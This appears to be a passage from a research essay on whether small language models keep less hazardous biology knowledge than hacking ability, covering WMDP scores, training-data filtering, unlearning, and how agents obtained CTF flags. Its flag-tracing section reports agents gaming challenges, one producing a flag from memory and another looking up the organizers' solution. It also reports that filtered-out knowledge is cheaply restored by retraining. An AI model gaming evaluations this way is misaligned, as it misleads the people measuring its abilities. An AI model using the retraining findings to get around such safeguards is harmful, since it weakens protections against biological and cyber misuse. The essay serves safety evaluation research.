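The small model retained slightly more in biology, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the difference could be chance. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, the true shares could be anywhere from about 67 to 76 percent in biology and 58 to 76 percent in cybersecurity. Compared with a different larger model, Yi-34B, Zephyr-7B retained less in biology (79 percent) than in cybersecurity (86 percent), but that difference could also be chance.

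The odds of answering correctly are another reasonable measure, and they favor the hypothesis even when Zephyr-7B is compared with GPT-4. GPT-4's odds were 2.3 times Zephyr-7B's in biology but only 1.4 times in cybersecurity, and correcting for guessing doesn't change which gap is wider. The two measures disagree because the cybersecurity questions were so much harder. GPT-4 scored only 27 points above chance on them, so Zephyr-7B's deficit of 9 points was a third of GPT-4's margin above chance. In biology, its deficit of 16 points was slightly less than a third of GPT-4's margin. A fair comparison needs biology and cybersecurity questions that are about equally hard for the larger model.

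The models also come from different developers who used different training data, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. All three date from 2023. Comparing current models from a single family would give a better answer.

Scores for one such family weakly support the hypothesis. In Google DeepMind's figures for Gemma 4, E4B retains about 59 percent of the 26-billion-parameter model's score above chance on graduate-level science questions and 67 percent on programming problems. But it retains only about 57 percent on command-line work, which is closer to what a hacking agent does. The evidence is also weak because the science questions require reasoning as well as recall, and the larger model is a mixture of experts.

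#### What the two halves measure

The cybersecurity half tests more than memory. Some of its questions are about common attack tools or the stages of an attack, and a model can answer these from memory. In 1,090 of the 2,225 questions, a model has to interpret program code, machine instructions or recorded network traffic. These come closer to testing a skill, although the model can't run anything to check its answer.

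The two halves therefore test different skills as well as different subjects. A small model might do badly in cybersecurity because it can't trace machine instructions without running them, rather than because it lacks rare facts. Scoring the interpretation questions separately from the rest would help distinguish these causes.

Li and colleagues warn that the biology half may have the opposite problem of overrepresenting memorized facts, because many of its questions come from open-access papers that models have probably seen in training. Models can also exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, so *Deep Ignorance* introduces stricter versions of the biology quiz. If small models rely on shortcuts more than large ones do, the 72 percent overstates how much biology Zephyr-7B kept.

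### Removing the knowledge

Researchers can also remove a model's knowledge of one field without changing its size. If the model then does much worse in that field but about as well in everything else, its ability in that field must depend on specific knowledge that other training can't replace.

*Deep Ignorance* describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch, some of them without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8 percent of the main training set. In the final stage of training, the milder filter used a second program to identify harmless documents among those flagged and keep them. Models trained with either filter did badly on the biology quiz, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

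The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their instructions, which is good evidence that they lacked facts rather than the ability to reason about biology. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are, because the test was a quiz that mostly measures facts. The unfiltered model also had only moderate knowledge, since the researchers stopped its training once it scored about 50 percent on the quiz, well below Zephyr-7B.

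*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. On medical text, they did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, leaving models comparable to an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

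The effect of filtering grew with model size because larger models normally learn more from specialist text. This supports the storage argument, since it suggests that much of a large model's advantage in medicine comes from specialist text and not from better general reasoning. To support the full hypothesis, researchers would also have to show that the effect grows more slowly with model size when they remove text about hacking.

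Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models that read protein sequences rather than language. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well models could predict the effects of mutations. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions for viral proteins, but models trained without viral proteins gained only 36 percent as much as models trained with them, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 60 percent. Much of the benefit of size therefore depended on specialist data, but some came from patterns that viral and other proteins share rather than from memorized examples.

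Filtering also leaves unused the capacity that the facts would have taken up in the model. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, far more than models with other safeguards did. However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining on that scale costs only about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. In their experiments, restoring the largest protein model's performance cost at most about $80. A small model's lack of biological knowledge is therefore a weak barrier against people with the right data and some expertise in training models.

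#### What happens when the field is hacking

Neither of the language-model studies filtered out text about hacking. The closest equivalent is the WMDP paper's method, which alters an already trained model so that it processes text on dangerous topics as a novice would. Li and colleagues applied it to biology and cybersecurity together, then tested the models on related academic subjects from MMLU.

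| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models' scores fell close to chance on both halves of the hazardous quiz. Ordinary knowledge suffered more in computing than in biology. Yi-34B lost 15 points in college computer science and 38 in computer security, but 6 in college biology, and Zephyr-7B shows a milder version of the same pattern. That would be expected if hacking shares more knowledge with ordinary computing than dangerous biology shares with ordinary biology. But scores in virology, the biology subject closest to the removed material, also collapsed in both models, so dangerous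 biology isn't neatly separate from ordinary biology either.

The evidence on programming is indirect, because the researchers gave the altered models written exams, not programming tasks. The computer science exam has only about 100 questions, and because the researchers removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, they can't say how much of the drop in scores came from removing cybersecurity. They expect removing knowledge to be more useful in biology, because most cybersecurity knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers.

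The method may also have hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it. Further training restored the cybersecurity score of a related 7-billion-parameter model. According to the paper's main text, this training used ordinary computing material, but according to a caption, it used text about hacking. If the main text is right, the model must have kept much of its hacking knowledge.

### Reasons to doubt the contrast

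Hacking depends on rare facts too. PrivEsc-LLM 4B usually failed to finish the Docker attack, possibly because it didn't know the technique. Published solutions helped much larger models solve many more CTF challenges. Attacks on modern defenses may need methods that only a few specialists have described. A test limited to school-level challenges would miss most of this dependence on rare facts and make hacking look more like pure skill than it is.

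Large models have even memorized details of particular competitions. For several years, Li asked new models about Hackergame, a CTF run by students at his university in China. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from the 2023 contest. Listing titles doesn't prove that a model has memorized the solutions, but it may have, because Hackergame's organizers publish those too.

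#### Do agents remember the answers?

If large models often solve CTFs by recalling published answers, they outperform small models partly because they have memorized more. Milner and colleagues traced how six large models obtained 1,056 flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Number or share of flags |
|---|---|
| It visibly attacked the target first | 72.9% |
| It worked out the answer by reasoning that people later checked | 10.9% |
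| Neither of these | 16.2% |
| Of those, the flag was simply exposed | 151 flags |
| Of those, the agent recalled it or looked it up elsewhere | 17 flags |

Direct recall and outside lookup together account for under 2 percent of the flags. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, wrote that the challenge was well known and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and found the organizers' solution online.

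This counts against the idea that CTF scores are mostly memorized answers. Memory could still matter a lot, because an agent that remembers a technique and then carries it out would count as attacking the target. It is easy to detect a recalled flag when the agent never touches the target, but recalling how to break a particular cipher looks the same as working it out. The figures also cover only large models. Small models presumably recall fewer solutions, which would lower the share they retain in hacking for a reason unrelated to skill.

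#### Looking facts up

A small model's limited memory matters less if it can consult a reference. A laptop running the model can store far more text on its disk than the model can hold in its parameters, and the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could use biology facts they were given but hadn't learned in training. The hypothesis may therefore hold only when a model answers from memory.

The evidence on whether looking things up helps is mixed even for large models. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, web browsing helped it in biology but not in hacking, as the hypothesis predicts. But Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score on CTF challenges from about 13 to 24 percent. Several of the agent's flags came from published solutions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from background knowledge. Both results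 could be right if search helps with hacking mainly when someone has already published the answer.

References will also help less, in both fields, if small models are bad at deciding what to look up.

#### Work that no quiz measures

Biology quizzes leave out much of what makes biology dangerous. Li and colleagues include some questions about fixing failed experiments, but multiple-choice questions can't test whether someone can carry out the work. The researchers also acknowledge the objection that materials and equipment may be the real obstacles, but reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken them and that knowledge can sometimes help people get around them.

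CTF scores measure whether a model can do the hacking itself, while biology quiz scores measure only whether it can answer questions about the work. If laboratory skill matters more than facts, a fact quiz would be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, whether small or large. Comparing CTF scores with quiz scores would therefore confuse the difference between the fields with the difference between doing a task and describing it.

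### An experiment that could decide it

A better test would use one family of models in several sizes, so that differences in training data matter less. Qwen3 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters would suit this because researchers have already tested most of these sizes on hacking tasks. All four should come from the same release, since a later 4-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter model at privilege escalation.

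Researchers would need the same kinds of task in both fields:

- short factual questions without answer options, so that guessing is worth almost nothing;
- problems that supply data or code to interpret;
- multi-step tasks in which the model acts and sees the results.

For biology, the multi-step tasks could be simulated experiments or data analysis on harmless subjects, like medicine in the token-level filtering study. Researchers could then compare biology with cybersecurity separately on factual recall and on multi-step tasks.

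Researchers should choose tasks on which the largest model scores about the same in biology and cybersecurity. This avoids the problem with the WMDP comparison, where the result depended on the measure. They would also have to score the largest model on new runs after choosing the tasks. Otherwise they would favor tasks it had solved by luck and exaggerate its lead over the smaller models.

Each model would attempt every task with no added documents, with reference material, and with irrelevant documents of the same length. The reference material should contain the facts a task needs but not the steps of its solution. The irrelevant documents would show how much extra text alone lowers a small model's score. All the models should first get a little practice with the format on tasks that aren't in the test, because small models often score zero for reasons unrelated to their knowledge or skill.

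| Without references | With references | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small models retain less in biology | Biology catches up with hacking | They lacked biology facts, as the hypothesis says |
| Small models retain less in biology | The gap remains | Biology requires something else that shrinks, such as harder reasoning |
| They retain about the same in both | Both rise by similar amounts | Hacking depends on rare facts about as much as biology does |
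| They retain about the same in both | Neither rises much | Missing facts are not the main problem in either field |

The test would need many tasks. Suppose the largest model solves 60 percent of the tasks in each field, and a small one retains 60 percent of that score in hacking and 45 percent in biology. Researchers would need roughly 550 tasks per field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, though fewer might be enough if they account for the models attempting the same tasks. With 40 tasks per field, the number in Cybench, they would usually miss it.

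A cheaper first step would be to compress a single model from 16 bits per parameter to 8 and then 4, and compare how quickly its scores fall in each field. Every version would have the same training data, which comparisons between models of different sizes can't guarantee. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models lost almost no stored facts at 8 bits but about two thirds at 4, so if biology depends more on memorized facts, biology scores should fall more sharply than hacking scores from 8 bits to 4. But their models held as many facts as they could store, and an ordinary model with spare capacity might lose less. Compression can also damage reasoning, so researchers would still need to check whether giving the model references restores the lost biology score.
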